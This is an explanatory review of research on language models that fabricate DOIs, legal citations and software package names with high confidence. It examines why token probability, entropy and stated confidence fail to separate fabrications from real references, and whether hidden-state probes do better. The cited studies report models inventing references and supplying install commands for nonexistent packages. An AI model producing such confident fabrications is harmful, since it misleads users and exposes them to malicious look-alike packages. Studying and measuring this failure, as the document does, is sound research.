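# Why output confidence misses fabricated facts in language models, and whether hidden states reveal them

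## What a confident error is and how confidence is measured

Large language models generate text one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on how likely it is to follow the preceding text. They sometimes generate false statements that sound as fluent and assured as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. Scholarly references are a well-documented example. A model asked for a source may return a properly formatted reference, with authors, a title, a journal and an identifier, for a work that does not exist.

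In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini the authors, title and year of 50 publications on COVID-19 and asked it to fill in the rest of each record, including the DOI (digital object identifier, the permanent code that a publisher registers for an article). The model left the DOI blank 38 times and supplied a wrong one 12 times. Eight of the wrong DOIs did not resolve at doi.org, and four led to other records. The model also had to list later papers citing each publication. For an article on nerve damage in long COVID, it listed five, one of them with the DOI 10.1016/j.jns.2024.120123, which has the format of a real DOI. The study scored none of the five DOIs as valid, though Boudourides cautions that this does not prove the listed titles fictitious.

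A fabricated identifier is an invented name or reference string, such as a DOI, ISBN, software package name or whole citation, that has the right form but no real referent. A DOI that belongs to an unrelated article also counts, because it does not lead to the work it is supposed to identify. Grounded content matches a real referent that the model learned in training or found in its context.

A confident error is a wrong answer to which the model's output assigns high confidence on a stated measure. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, define hallucination as confident error, meaning wrong information delivered without appropriate qualification, so their measure is the wording. Other measures can give a different result, because a model may hedge in words while giving every token of its answer a high probability. The 12 wrong DOIs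 are confident errors by the wording measure, because the model could leave the field blank and mostly did. Boudourides recorded no other measure of confidence for them.

### Why identifiers make a clean test

Rao and Callison-Burch point out in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) that publishers' databases record the correct DOI for an article, whereas free text often has no agreed answer to check against. Checking a DOI means confirming that it opens the cited article, not just that the link works. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health. Of the 33 DOIs it attached to fabricated citations, 21 opened real but unrelated articles and 12 were dead. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents the same pattern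 at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, where a fabricated reference on few-shot learning carried the preprint number of a real paper with a different title and different authors.

A web search can also mislead, because web pages copy invented references. *CiteAnchor* (2026) describes a checker that ignores these copies and looks for a bibliographic record. A dead DOI does not prove that a paper is fake, since a typing error can produce one. In *The fake citation landscape*, Morley, who works for a company that sells citation checking, gives the example of a real dental study cited with a bad DOI. The reliable test is whether the registered record matches the cited title and authors.

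The form of a DOI is easy to learn. The International DOI Foundation's handbook chapter *Numbering* specifies "10.", a code for the registrant, a slash, and a suffix the registrant chooses. Many registrants construct the suffix by a rule. In 10.1006/jmbi.1998.2354, an example from Crossref's publisher guide *Constructing your identifiers*, the suffix consists of a journal code, the year of acceptance and the article's place in the order of acceptance. A model that has met many such strings in training can reproduce everything up to the final number. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) observe in *MuninAI* that a person who would catch a wrong title at once cannot recognise a wrong DOI by its format. Their research assistant accepts titles in place of DOIs because a model required to give a DOI it doesn't have will make up a plausible one.

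The final number is different. A serial number like 2354 depends on when a journal accepted a manuscript, so it can't be worked out from the article's subject or argument. The Foundation and ISO's current standard, *Information and documentation — Digital object identifier system*, both call the DOI an "opaque string", meaning that the number reveals nothing about the article. A model asked for a DOI has to go the other way, from article to number, and here Boudourides's claim that nobody can guess or infer a DOI is a little too strong. Crossref lists an Oxford University Press DOI, 10.1093/ageing/29.1.57, whose suffix appears to be volume, issue and page, so anyone who knows those could build it. Serial numbers are the clearest cases, because a model without a search tool can get them right only by recall.

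### From hidden state to next token

A model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every vector using the vectors for the preceding tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state.

To continue the text, the model takes the last token's hidden state after the final layer, $h$, and compares it with one learned vector $w_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product, $z_i = w_i \cdot h$, which gives each candidate a raw score. The softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

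$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A token whose raw score is 2 points above another's is about 7.4 times as probable. The model draws a token from this distribution, or takes the most probable one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. It therefore generates a DOI as a series of predictions, each based on the text so far, without checking a registry. Because the probabilities only measure how likely each token is to come next, a DOI can be very probable and still belong to no article.

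### Output confidence

Output confidence is any score computed from what the model emits. The most direct is token probability, the $p_i$ of the emitted token. The probabilities multiply over a string of tokens, so ten digits at 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.35. Researchers often use the average per token instead (0.9 here), or the lowest single value. The choice matters a good deal for identifiers such as DOIs. Every DOI, real or not, contains "10." and a slash, so an average mixes the model's confidence in those characters with its confidence in the digits.

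Token entropy describes how spread out the distribution was before the model drew from it:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose the next token has to be a single digit. If all ten digits are equally probable, the entropy $H$ is 3.3 bits. If one digit has probability 0.97 and the other nine share the rest equally, $H$ is 0.3 bits. Low entropy means that the model puts most of the probability on one or a few tokens. The survey *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) gives the usual reasoning that high entropy suggests a guess and so a possible hallucination. It also notes that this reasoning can fail because learned patterns can give a guess a high probability.

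Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. The model generates "90%" token by token, like any other text, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that such self-reports are often mis-scaled. P(True) instead uses the probability the model assigns to the token "true" when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is true or false, so the model doesn't have to state a number. Kadavath and colleagues studied P(True) in 2022 alongside P(IK), for "I know". Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues explain in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) that P(IK) predicts whether the model knows the answer before it has produced one. P(IK) needs its own training, so it has more in common with a probe than with the output scores.

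Semantic entropy, which Gumaan credits to Farquhar and colleagues (2024), is computed by asking the model the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning and taking the entropy over the groups. The grouping keeps two phrasings of one fact from counting as disagreement. With ten answers, the entropy ranges from 0 bits if they all share one meaning to about 3.3 bits if they all differ. A bare DOI has no paraphrases, so for DOIs the measure depends only on whether the samples repeat the same string. It therefore measures stability, and a model that returned the same invented DOI all ten times would score as perfectly certain.

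### Calibration without separation

A confidence score is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of answers given 80% confidence are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard summary measure, expected calibration error, for which a perfect score is zero. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

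Separation is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and it has a simple reading. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random, with scores $s^+$ and $s^-$. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher score, with half credit for ties:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

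Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Now take 100 citations, of which 60 are real and 40 fabricated, and give every one of them a confidence of 0.60. They all fall in one bin, where average confidence is 0.60 and the share of real citations is 0.60, so the calibration error is zero. But there are 2,400 ways to pair a real citation with a fabricated one, every pair is a tie, and AUROC is 0.5. Any cut-off on this score either keeps all 100 citations or throws all 100 away. (Yona and colleagues make the same point with a constant score of 0.6.)

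Suppose instead that the real citations get 0.99 and the fabricated ones 0.98. Average confidence is then 0.986 although only 60% are real, so calibration is very poor. Yet AUROC is 1.0, and a cut-off at 0.985 removes all 40 fabrications and keeps all 60 real citations.

Ordinary recalibration rescales confidence scores without changing the order of the answers. Temperature scaling is the common example, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that AUROC does not change under any such rescaling. Recalibration could lower the 0.99s and 0.98s to more sensible values, but it cannot improve the constant 0.60, which is already right on average.

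Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to decide in advance whether to solve a mathematics problem or pass it to a stronger system. One version chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and was able to solve 81.8%, so the two rates nearly matched in aggregate. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, compared with the 81.8% that would have been right if it had attempted every problem.

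Most real AUROC scores fall between 0.5 and 1.0, and a middling score is less useful than it sounds. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the share of correct answers withheld was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

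AUROC also depends on which answers are pooled. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. For one question, nine responses are correct and all ten score 1; for the other, one response is correct and all ten score 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5 because the score differs only between the questions. Similarly, a citation score could have a high pooled AUROC because it separates well-covered topics from obscure ones, yet be useless for picking out the invented reference in a single list.

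### Hidden states and probes

Each of these measures reduces the output to a single score. A model computes a hidden state for every token at every layer, typically with thousands of entries, but only the last token's final-layer state feeds directly into the next prediction. The hidden states might therefore differ between a recalled DOI and an invented one in a way that no output score preserves.

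The usual way to look for such a difference is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a label from hidden states. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries plus a constant, $w \cdot h + b$, and compares it with a threshold. A researcher would record hidden states while the model writes real and fabricated references, label each reference by checking it against a bibliographic database, and fit the probe to the labels. They would then measure the probe's AUROC on references not used to fit it.

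A high AUROC shows that the label can be decoded from the hidden states, at least for references like those in the training data. It does not show that the model represents the reference as false, because the probe learns whatever features predict the researcher's labels. If most of the fabricated references concern obscure topics, a probe can score well by detecting obscurity rather than fabrication.

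Decoding a difference from a hidden state also does not show that the model uses it, since the difference may have no effect on the output. To show that the model uses it, one has to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes as well. A failed probe does not prove that the difference is absent, because the difference may be at another layer or in a form that no weighted sum can detect.

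This leaves open why output confidence fails on fabricated identifiers and whether anything inside the model does better. The failure needs explaining because one might expect a model with no stored number to spread its probability evenly over the digits. Yona and colleagues doubt that anything inside the model does better, because they take the poor generalisation of existing truthfulness probes as a sign that the information is often missing from the hidden states too. Other researchers hold that the hidden states keep a difference that the output loses.

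## What output confidence shows on fabricated citations and identifiers

Fabricated references remain common, although rates vary widely between models. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercially available models for references in four academic fields and searched for the resulting 69,557 citations in three bibliographic databases. The share without an adequate match ran from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5. The true fabrication rates are probably a little lower, since a web search for 75 of the unmatched citations found that 8 were real. GPT-5-mini did better than the older GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). All four are small, cheap models, so these rates may not hold for either company's largest ones.

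Far fewer fabrications appear in published papers. GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and reported 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them, or about 1%. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* classifies those 100 citations and notes that 92% of the affected papers contained only one or two. The count leaves out any fabrications that GPTZero's tool missed.

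### Stated confidence on wrong article numbers

Counts like these don't show how confident the models were. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B which articles of two data-protection laws cover which subjects, and recorded the models' stated confidence. The laws were the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is discussed extensively online, and Saudi Arabia's much newer Personal Data Protection Law.

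She wrote 60 questions on each law and asked each one in Arabic and English. Some asked which article covers a given subject, such as transferring data abroad. Others named an article and asked the model to confirm its subject. The rest were traps with no valid answer, such as a question about a deadline that appears only in the Saudi implementing regulations. The prompt let the model answer that no such article exists or that it was unsure, so no model had to guess. Because of limits on free access, she collected only 372 of the 720 planned responses, including just 55 from Gemini.

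On direct questions about the GDPR, the models gave the right article 94% to 100% of the time. On the Saudi law, they gave it 7% to 40% of the time and fabricated citations in 60% to 77% of their responses. The language of the question made no consistent difference. On the trap questions, the models correctly abstained 89.3% of the time for the GDPR and 50.0% for the Saudi law.

Stated confidence was far too high on the 90 fabricated citations, averaging 0.91 and reaching 0.8 or more for 91.1% of them. Correct responses averaged slightly higher, at 0.95. Incorrect responses as a whole averaged 0.84, but these also include errors such as needless abstentions.

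Even the gap of 0.04 between correct responses and fabrications may have little to do with fabrication. Of the 90 fabrications, 82 were about the Saudi law, whereas Alrajeh's accuracy figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the correct responses were about the GDPR. If the models were slightly less confident about Saudi law in general, the same gap would appear even if stated confidence did not distinguish right Saudi articles from wrong ones. Alrajeh gives neither an AUROC nor separate confidence figures for the two laws, so her data don't show whether this explains the gap.

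On answerable questions about the Saudi law, 40% of the wrong article numbers fell within three of the right one, and the most common error was to be off by one. The law has 43 articles, so a random wrong choice would fall within three at most 14% of the time. Certain articles also recurred among the errors. The models wrongly cited Article 13, on the duty to inform people, 12 times and Article 7, on making consent a condition, 10 times.

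This partly explains why a model without the right number doesn't spread its probability evenly. It may know roughly where in the law a subject belongs, and the first view below starts from this kind of partial memory. The parallel with DOIs is imperfect, because laws group related subjects together, so knowing the subject narrows down the article number, while nothing comparable narrows down a journal's serial number.

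### Stated confidence and entropy in four small models

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports that four open models were more confident when they fabricated than when they were right, which is a stronger result than overconfidence. The models were OLMo-3 7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B. When they were asked how confident they were, the AUROC of their replies ranged from 0.28 to 0.36, meaning that a correct answer ranked above a fabrication in only about three comparisons out of ten.

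A reliably inverted score is still informative, because anyone who knew of the inversion could reverse the score and get an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72. The number of answers behind the result is also unclear. The paper's description of its text signals covers response length, hedging phrases and refusals, but not stated confidence.

The main experiment put 200 questions to each of the four models, which gave 800 responses. Half the questions had answers, including 20 about true but implausible facts, such as wombats' cube-shaped droppings. The 100 questions without answers included 25 about invented people or papers, 25 about invented historical events, 25 about private or future matters, and 25 designed to draw out fabricated citations.

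Token entropy had a pooled AUROC of 0.757 on these responses, and no single text feature exceeded 0.70. Mason and Anand also tried five other models through a commercial service, up to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, and got AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.88. But these figures measure how well entropy separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not right responses from wrong ones. The four small models were right 75.8% of the time, counting a suitable refusal as right, so they made about 194 errors. Even if every error fell on an unanswerable question, at least 206 of the 400 responses to those questions were acceptable, so more than half of the supposedly fabricated responses were not fabrications.

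The more practical test used entropy to choose which responses to check, and the system replaced any fabrication it found with an abstention. Checking 30% of responses raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2% when they were chosen by entropy and to 87.6% when they were chosen by length. Random checks would have raised it to about 83%. Entropy therefore helps, but the comparison with length is not quite fair, because the test set balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect responses within each category, which removed much of the information the length method could use.

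Mason and Anand report that citations reverse the usual entropy pattern, with fabricated citations showing lower entropy than real ones. Their explanation is that a model can fluently produce something like "Smith et al., 2024", whereas a real reference requires specific details that the model is less certain about. If this is right, a filter that flags high entropy would flag the real citations first.

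This reversal is plausible, but for now it is closer to a hypothesis than a measured result. The paper gives no number for it and could not easily get one from its question set, which has 25 prompts meant to produce fabricated citations and none meant to produce real ones. Two of the paper's figure captions also contradict each other on the general direction, with one describing high entropy on plausible fabrications and the other describing lower entropy on fabricated responses.

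It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's argument for trusting entropy. Mason and Anand argue that standard training cannot give a model low entropy on wrong tokens, because its confidence and its token probabilities come from the same computation. A fluently invented citation with low entropy would be a counterexample. Training pushes a model to match its training text, but on a question about a paper that it has barely memorized, or that never existed, its most probable string need not be true.

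Their remedy is a combined system that checks citations with a bibliographic lookup and uses entropy to choose which ordinary responses to check. At the 30% budget it reached 91.8%, compared with 90.2% for entropy alone, a difference of about 13 responses out of 800. At the 10% budget it did slightly worse, at 81.1% against 81.7%. These results are too close to show how much the lookup adds, though it is surely the right tool for citations. It also has to match the title and authors, since a fabricated citation can include a real article's DOI.

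### What the impossibility theorems establish

Mason and Anand also offer a proof that nobody can reliably detect fabrication from text alone, and they present internal signals such as entropy as the solution. Their "representational" theorem concerns a question that has an answer in one possible world and none in another, such as what a Dr Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay in a 2021 study. In world A the study exists, and an honest model gives the study's conclusion, $r$. In world B it doesn't, and an honest model abstains, written $\bot$.

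Let $\pi(x \mid q)$ be the probability that the model gives response $x$ to question $q$, and let $\epsilon$ be the permitted error rate, which has to be below one half. To be honest in both worlds, the model would have to satisfy

$$\pi(r \mid q) \geq 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(\bot \mid q) \geq 1 - \epsilon.$$

The two probabilities would then add up to at least $2(1-\epsilon)$, which is more than 1. So no model can do both.

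The proof is valid, but it doesn't favour internal signals over text. It uses only the fact that the model's response depends on the question and on nothing else that differs between the worlds. The same holds for a hidden state. In a model without a search tool, the hidden state at the end of the question is

$$h = g(q, \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the trained weights. The entropy of the next token is in turn a function of $h$ and the weights. If the question and the weights are the same in both worlds, the hidden state and the entropy must be the same too. A supervisor with access to every number inside the model could no more distinguish world A from world B than one who saw only the text.

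In real models, the weights could differ between a world where Yamamoto's study exists and one where it doesn't, because other papers might have cited the study and left traces of it in the training data. This is why anyone expects hidden states to differ between real and invented references. But if the weights can differ, so can the text the model produces, and the theorem no longer applies to either the hidden states or the text. Only experiments can show whether the hidden states keep more of the difference than the text does.

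The paper's "learnability" theorem concerns a model that can consult retrieved documents and so could in principle behave differently in the two worlds. A supervisor rewards the model's responses but can do only a limited amount of checking. When checking a reference would exceed that limit, the supervisor sees only the text, so a reference that reads the same in both worlds gets the same reward. The training updates are then also the same, so the model can't learn to give the reference in world A and abstain in world B.

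The theorem relies mainly on the assumption that checking takes too much effort, which usually isn't true for a DOI. Naser's searches took a median of 1.2 seconds per citation across three databases. The theorem allows for internal signals, because different documents could produce different hidden states, but it doesn't show that those states would distinguish grounded content from fabrication. In the formal model that accompanies the paper, Mason and Anand assume that fabrications have a distinguishable origin, and they acknowledge that whether real signals behave this way is an empirical question.

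In practice, a citation's text also helps distinguish fabrications from real references. Naser trained a classifier on citation text alone, with no access to a database or to the model. It separated matched from unmatched citations with an AUROC of 0.876, or 0.834 on citations from models outside its training data. Many fabrications are evidently distinguishable from real references, which is consistent with the theorems because they only require that some are not.

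### Evidence against a general inversion

Larger models don't show the inversion that Mason and Anand found in stated confidence. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models from four companies 2,925 descriptions and asked which of two similar scientists each description fitted. A final detail ruled out one of the two. The researchers ran each model with more and with less reasoning, for eight settings in all.

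In seven of the eight settings, stated confidence averaged 6 to 21 points lower, out of 100, on wrong answers than on right ones. With less reasoning, GPT-5.2 averaged 90.8 when right and 83.6 when wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 72.2 and 62.5. The exception was DeepSeek V3.2 Chat, which averaged about 85 in both cases. Average confidence on wrong answers still ranged from 62 to 93, although a pure guess between two names warrants only 50.

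These results count against a general rule that models are most confident when they are wrong. They don't rule out an inversion on citations, because choosing between two real scientists never requires the model to make anything up. The two studies also differ in model size and the kind of question. Mason and Anand compared easy facts with questions about invented things, while Hu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to questions of one kind. Either difference could explain the disagreement, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

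Two groups of answers can also differ on average and still be hard to separate. Hu and colleagues tested several detectors on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.528, and SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between repeated samples, had 0.580. Both are close to chance, presumably because the model often repeats the same wrong choice across samples.

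Agreement between samples looks more useful for citations. Naser ran each citation prompt three times per model, and 88.9% of the citations that appeared in at least two runs were real, compared with 58% of all citations. The share was 95.6% for works that at least three different models cited. So some fabrications vary between runs, and this form of output confidence can catch them. It misses the fabrications that a model repeats, which make up about one in nine repeated citations, and it wrongly flags real references that appear only once.

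### Confident wording in code

When a model invents a software package name, an attacker can register that name and publish malicious code under it. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that no one could satisfy. Many named a package that doesn't exist, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. They gave these and 91 similar but solvable requests to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters.

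The models produced ungrounded code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused only 31%. One request was for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a fictitious JavaScript package, and 16 of the 17 models complied. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. Models with at least 80 billion parameters still complied with 85% of the requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages.

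Dasu and colleagues classified 66% of the hallucinations as confident fabrications, meaning complete code with no caveat. Another 19% came with a warning that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible. Warnings were more common in stronger models. They accompanied 29% of hallucinations from the three models that hallucinated least, but only 4% from the two oldest.

The 66% comes from another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which read each response and labelled how it handled the request. Its behaviour labels matched human ones on 67% of the 42 hallucinations that both had identified, so the 66% is approximate. Dasu and colleagues did not measure token probabilities or ask the models for their confidence, so these fabrications count as confident errors only because of their wording.

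Unlike the invented DOI, the false name in most of these requests came from the user, and the model's mistake was to accept it and make up details to go with it. The model could copy the name from the prompt, so there was no reason for its confidence in the name to be low. Any uncertainty would have to show up where the model went along with the request, or in the options and commands it invented.

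### Why recalibration does not help

If a model is too confident in its fabrications, the obvious remedy is to lower its confidence. Temperature scaling does this for a single confidence score $p$ by dividing its log-odds by a constant $T$, usually greater than 1:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to a score $s$, using answers already known to be right or wrong:

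$$f(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}.$$

Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling when $a$ is positive, keep the scores in the same order, so they leave AUROC unchanged. The adjusted scores may be much better calibrated, but any set of answers that a cut-off on them selects could already be selected by a cut-off on the original scores.

The four hypothetical answers in the table follow the reversal Mason and Anand describe, with ordinary errors scoring low and the fabricated citation scoring high.

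| Answer | Right? | Original confidence | Temperature scaling, $T = 2$ | Platt scaling with a separate curve for citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fact | Yes | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary error | No | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Real citation | Yes | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Fabricated citation | No | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.22 |

Of the four pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, the right answer scores higher in the two with the ordinary error and lower in the two with the fabricated citation, so the AUROC before scaling is 0.5. Temperature scaling lowers the average confidence from 0.79 to 0.68, closer to the true share of right answers, 0.50. But the fabricated citation still has the highest score, and AUROC is still 0.5.

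Platt scaling can also reverse the order of the scores. This happens when the fitted $a$ is negative, and it turns an AUROC of 0.28 into 0.72. Reversal would help with a score that is inverted on every kind of question, as stated confidence was in the four small models. It doesn't help in this example, because it would correct the ranking of the citations but spoil the ranking of the ordinary answers.

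In the last column, the recalibrator receives a second input: whether the answer is a citation. It can then use a rising curve for ordinary answers ($a = 10$, $b = -7.5$) and a falling one for citations ($a = -10$, $b = 8.25$). Both right answers now outrank both wrong ones, and AUROC rises to 1.0. A perfect result is easy to get with four conveniently chosen numbers. In practice, this would require enough checked citations, and the reversal would have to hold for new topics and models.

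The extra input can also be implicit. Temperature scaling can change the order of answers if it is applied to the model's raw scores for every possible next token before the chosen token's probability is calculated. Suppose one chosen token has a probability of 0.50 and a single alternative at 0.50, while another has a probability of 0.45 and 55 alternatives at 0.01 each. At $T = 0.5$, which sharpens the distribution, the first stays at 0.50 and the second rises to 0.97. The order changes because the calculation uses the probabilities of the alternatives as well as that of the chosen token.

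Recalibration can therefore improve the ranking only if it uses information that the original score left out. For citations, this could be the agreement between repeated samples, the text of the reference, or the hidden state, which would make the recalibrator a probe.

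## First view: confident errors follow from limited memory

A model without a search tool has to store an article's serial number to get it right. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Guo and Li (2026) show that under a standard measure of error, the best use of limited memory is to accept every fact with high confidence and some falsehoods with exactly the same confidence. They argue that limited memory therefore leads to confident errors, rather than to forgotten facts that the model is unsure of.

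### Membership testing

Guo and Li treat the model as a function that scores claims. They start with a large universe of plausible claims, such as every 13-digit string that might be on a list of valid IDs. A small number of these claims, chosen at random, are true. These are the facts, and the rest are non-facts. Training gives the model information about which claims are facts and produces its weights $W$. Given any claim, the trained model returns a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the claim is a fact.

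Computer scientists call this task membership testing, and the Bloom filter, introduced in 1970, is a compact tool for it. It is an array of bits that all start at 0. To store an item, the filter computes several positions in the array from the item's characters and sets the bits there to 1. To test an item, it computes the positions again and returns "yes" if all those bits are 1. It therefore always returns "yes" for a stored item, but it also returns "yes" for an item that was never stored if other items happen to have set all of its bits.

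The memory budget in Guo and Li's theory is how much information, in bits, the weights hold about which claims are facts. They write it as the mutual information $I(W;\mathcal{K})$, where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of known facts. It can be much smaller than the model, because most of the weights serve other purposes, such as grammar and reasoning.

### How many bits a fact needs

Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of the model's scores on facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution of its scores on non-facts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first departs from the second:

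$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_K(x) \log_2 \frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}.$$

Guo and Li's main result is that, when facts are a tiny share of the universe, the least memory per fact needed to keep errors within given limits equals the smallest KL divergence between any two score distributions that respect those limits. They prove that no model can meet the limits with less memory and that some scheme, though possibly impractical, comes arbitrarily close to this minimum.

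For example, suppose a model answers only yes or no, and accepts all $n$ facts along with a fraction $q$ of the non-facts. The KL divergence is then $\log_2(1/q)$. Now imagine a long numbered list of rules, each of which accepts any given claim at random with probability $q$. A rule accepts all the facts with probability $q^n$, so finding one that does takes a search through about $1/q^n$ rules. The model then stores that rule's number, which takes $n\log_2(1/q)$ bits, or 6.6 bits per fact if $q$ is 1%. The rules were checked only against the facts, so the chosen rule still accepts a fraction $q$ of the non-facts.

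### Why some non-facts get the same score as facts

A language model could in principle give doubtful claims intermediate scores. Guo and Li measure error by log loss, which is $-\ln \hat{x}$ for a fact that the model scores at $\hat{x}$ and $-\ln(1-\hat{x})$ for a non-fact with the same score. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A non-fact scored at 0.99 has a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.69 for one scored at 0.5.

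Even so, their Theorem 4.1 leaves no middle scores. If $\varepsilon_K$ and $\varepsilon_N$ are the average losses allowed on facts and non-facts, the score that needs the least memory gives every fact the same value $x^*$. It gives most non-facts 0 and the remaining fraction $q^*$ of them the value $x^*$, where

$$x^* = e^{-\varepsilon_K}, \qquad q^* = \frac{\varepsilon_N}{-\ln(1-x^*)}.$$

The memory this takes is $\log_2(1/q^*)$ bits per fact. Turned round, a model with $b$ bits per fact has $q^* = 2^{-b}$.

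The middle scores disappear because the KL divergence takes non-facts into account only at scores that facts also receive. If a non-fact has a score that no fact ever gets, the model has already distinguished it from the facts, and lowering its score to 0 reduces the loss without using more memory. So the only non-facts left with scores above 0 are those the model can't distinguish from facts.

No threshold can remove these errors while keeping any of the facts. A threshold between 0 and $x^*$ accepts every fact along with the fraction $q^*$ of non-facts, and a threshold above $x^*$ rejects every claim. Recalibration doesn't help either, because any function of the score gives the facts and these non-facts the same new value.

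### A worked example

The figures below come from applying the theorem to a universe of $10^{13}$ strings, the number of possible 13-digit IDs. If training gives equal weight to facts and non-facts, the total loss $-\ln x - q^*\ln(1-x)$ is lowest at $x^* = 1/(1+q^*)$.

| Memory per fact | Share of non-facts accepted, $q^*$ | Score of every accepted claim, $x^*$ | Non-facts accepted out of $10^{13}$ |
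|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 25% | 0.80 | 2.5 trillion |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 0.999 | 10 billion |
| 20 bits | 0.0001% | 0.999999 | 10 million |

More memory makes the errors rarer but also more confident. (The third view below takes up a different claim, that confident errors grow with scale.)

On an equal mix of facts and non-facts, the score is calibrated at every level of memory. With 2 bits per fact, 100 facts and 100 non-facts produce 125 accepted claims. All 125 score 0.80, and 100 of them are true, so the score can't be used to separate the true accepted claims from the false ones. AUROC over all 200 claims is still 0.875, because the other 75 non-facts score 0.

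With 10 bits per fact, AUROC rises to 0.9995. But if the list contains 10,000 real IDs, the model still accepts about a million non-facts for every fact. A string drawn at random from those it accepts would almost certainly be false, yet would have a confidence of 0.999. The score is calibrated only for the mix of claims used in training, and a model that makes up a string of digits draws from a very different mix.

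Guo and Li also conclude that removing all false positives takes unlimited memory unless the model rejects everything. That holds for an unlimited universe of strings, but a complete and exact list of 10,000 strings out of $10^{13}$ takes only about 31 bits per string.

A model can also lower its false positives by giving up some of the facts. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, derive a limit on this trade for any score that carries at most $R$ bits of information per fact. If a threshold accepts a share $\alpha$ of the facts, the share $\beta$ of non-facts that it accepts satisfies, in bits,

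$$\beta \geq 2^{-(R + h(\alpha))/\alpha},$$

where $h(\alpha) = -\alpha\log_2\alpha - (1-\alpha)\log_2(1-\alpha)$. With 2 bits per fact, a threshold that accepts every fact must accept at least 25% of non-facts. The minimum falls to 15% if it accepts 90% of the facts, and to 1.6% if it accepts half of them.

The score in Theorem 4.1 can't reach the lower figures, because any threshold on it accepts all the facts or none. Developers could get near them only by training the model for that trade-off from the start. So the identical scores result partly from using log loss, not from limited memory alone.

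### Experiments with random strings and ISBNs

Guo and Li tested the theorem on two-layer transformers with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters. They drew 15,145 random strings of letters as facts and trained each model to score these high and other random strings low. As predicted, many non-facts scored as high as the facts. The results fit the prediction less closely when training gave the facts little weight, because the scores of both groups then spread out.

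To measure the match, they calculated the KL divergence between the two sets of scores and compared it with the smallest divergence that the theorem allows for the same losses. The models' divergence was about 12% above this minimum. In one run that weighted facts and non-facts equally, the divergence was 1.81 bits per fact and the minimum was 1.61. At that minimum, the theorem predicts that 33% of non-facts share the facts' score. When facts had four times the weight of non-facts, the minimum fell to 1.31 bits and the predicted share rose to 40%.

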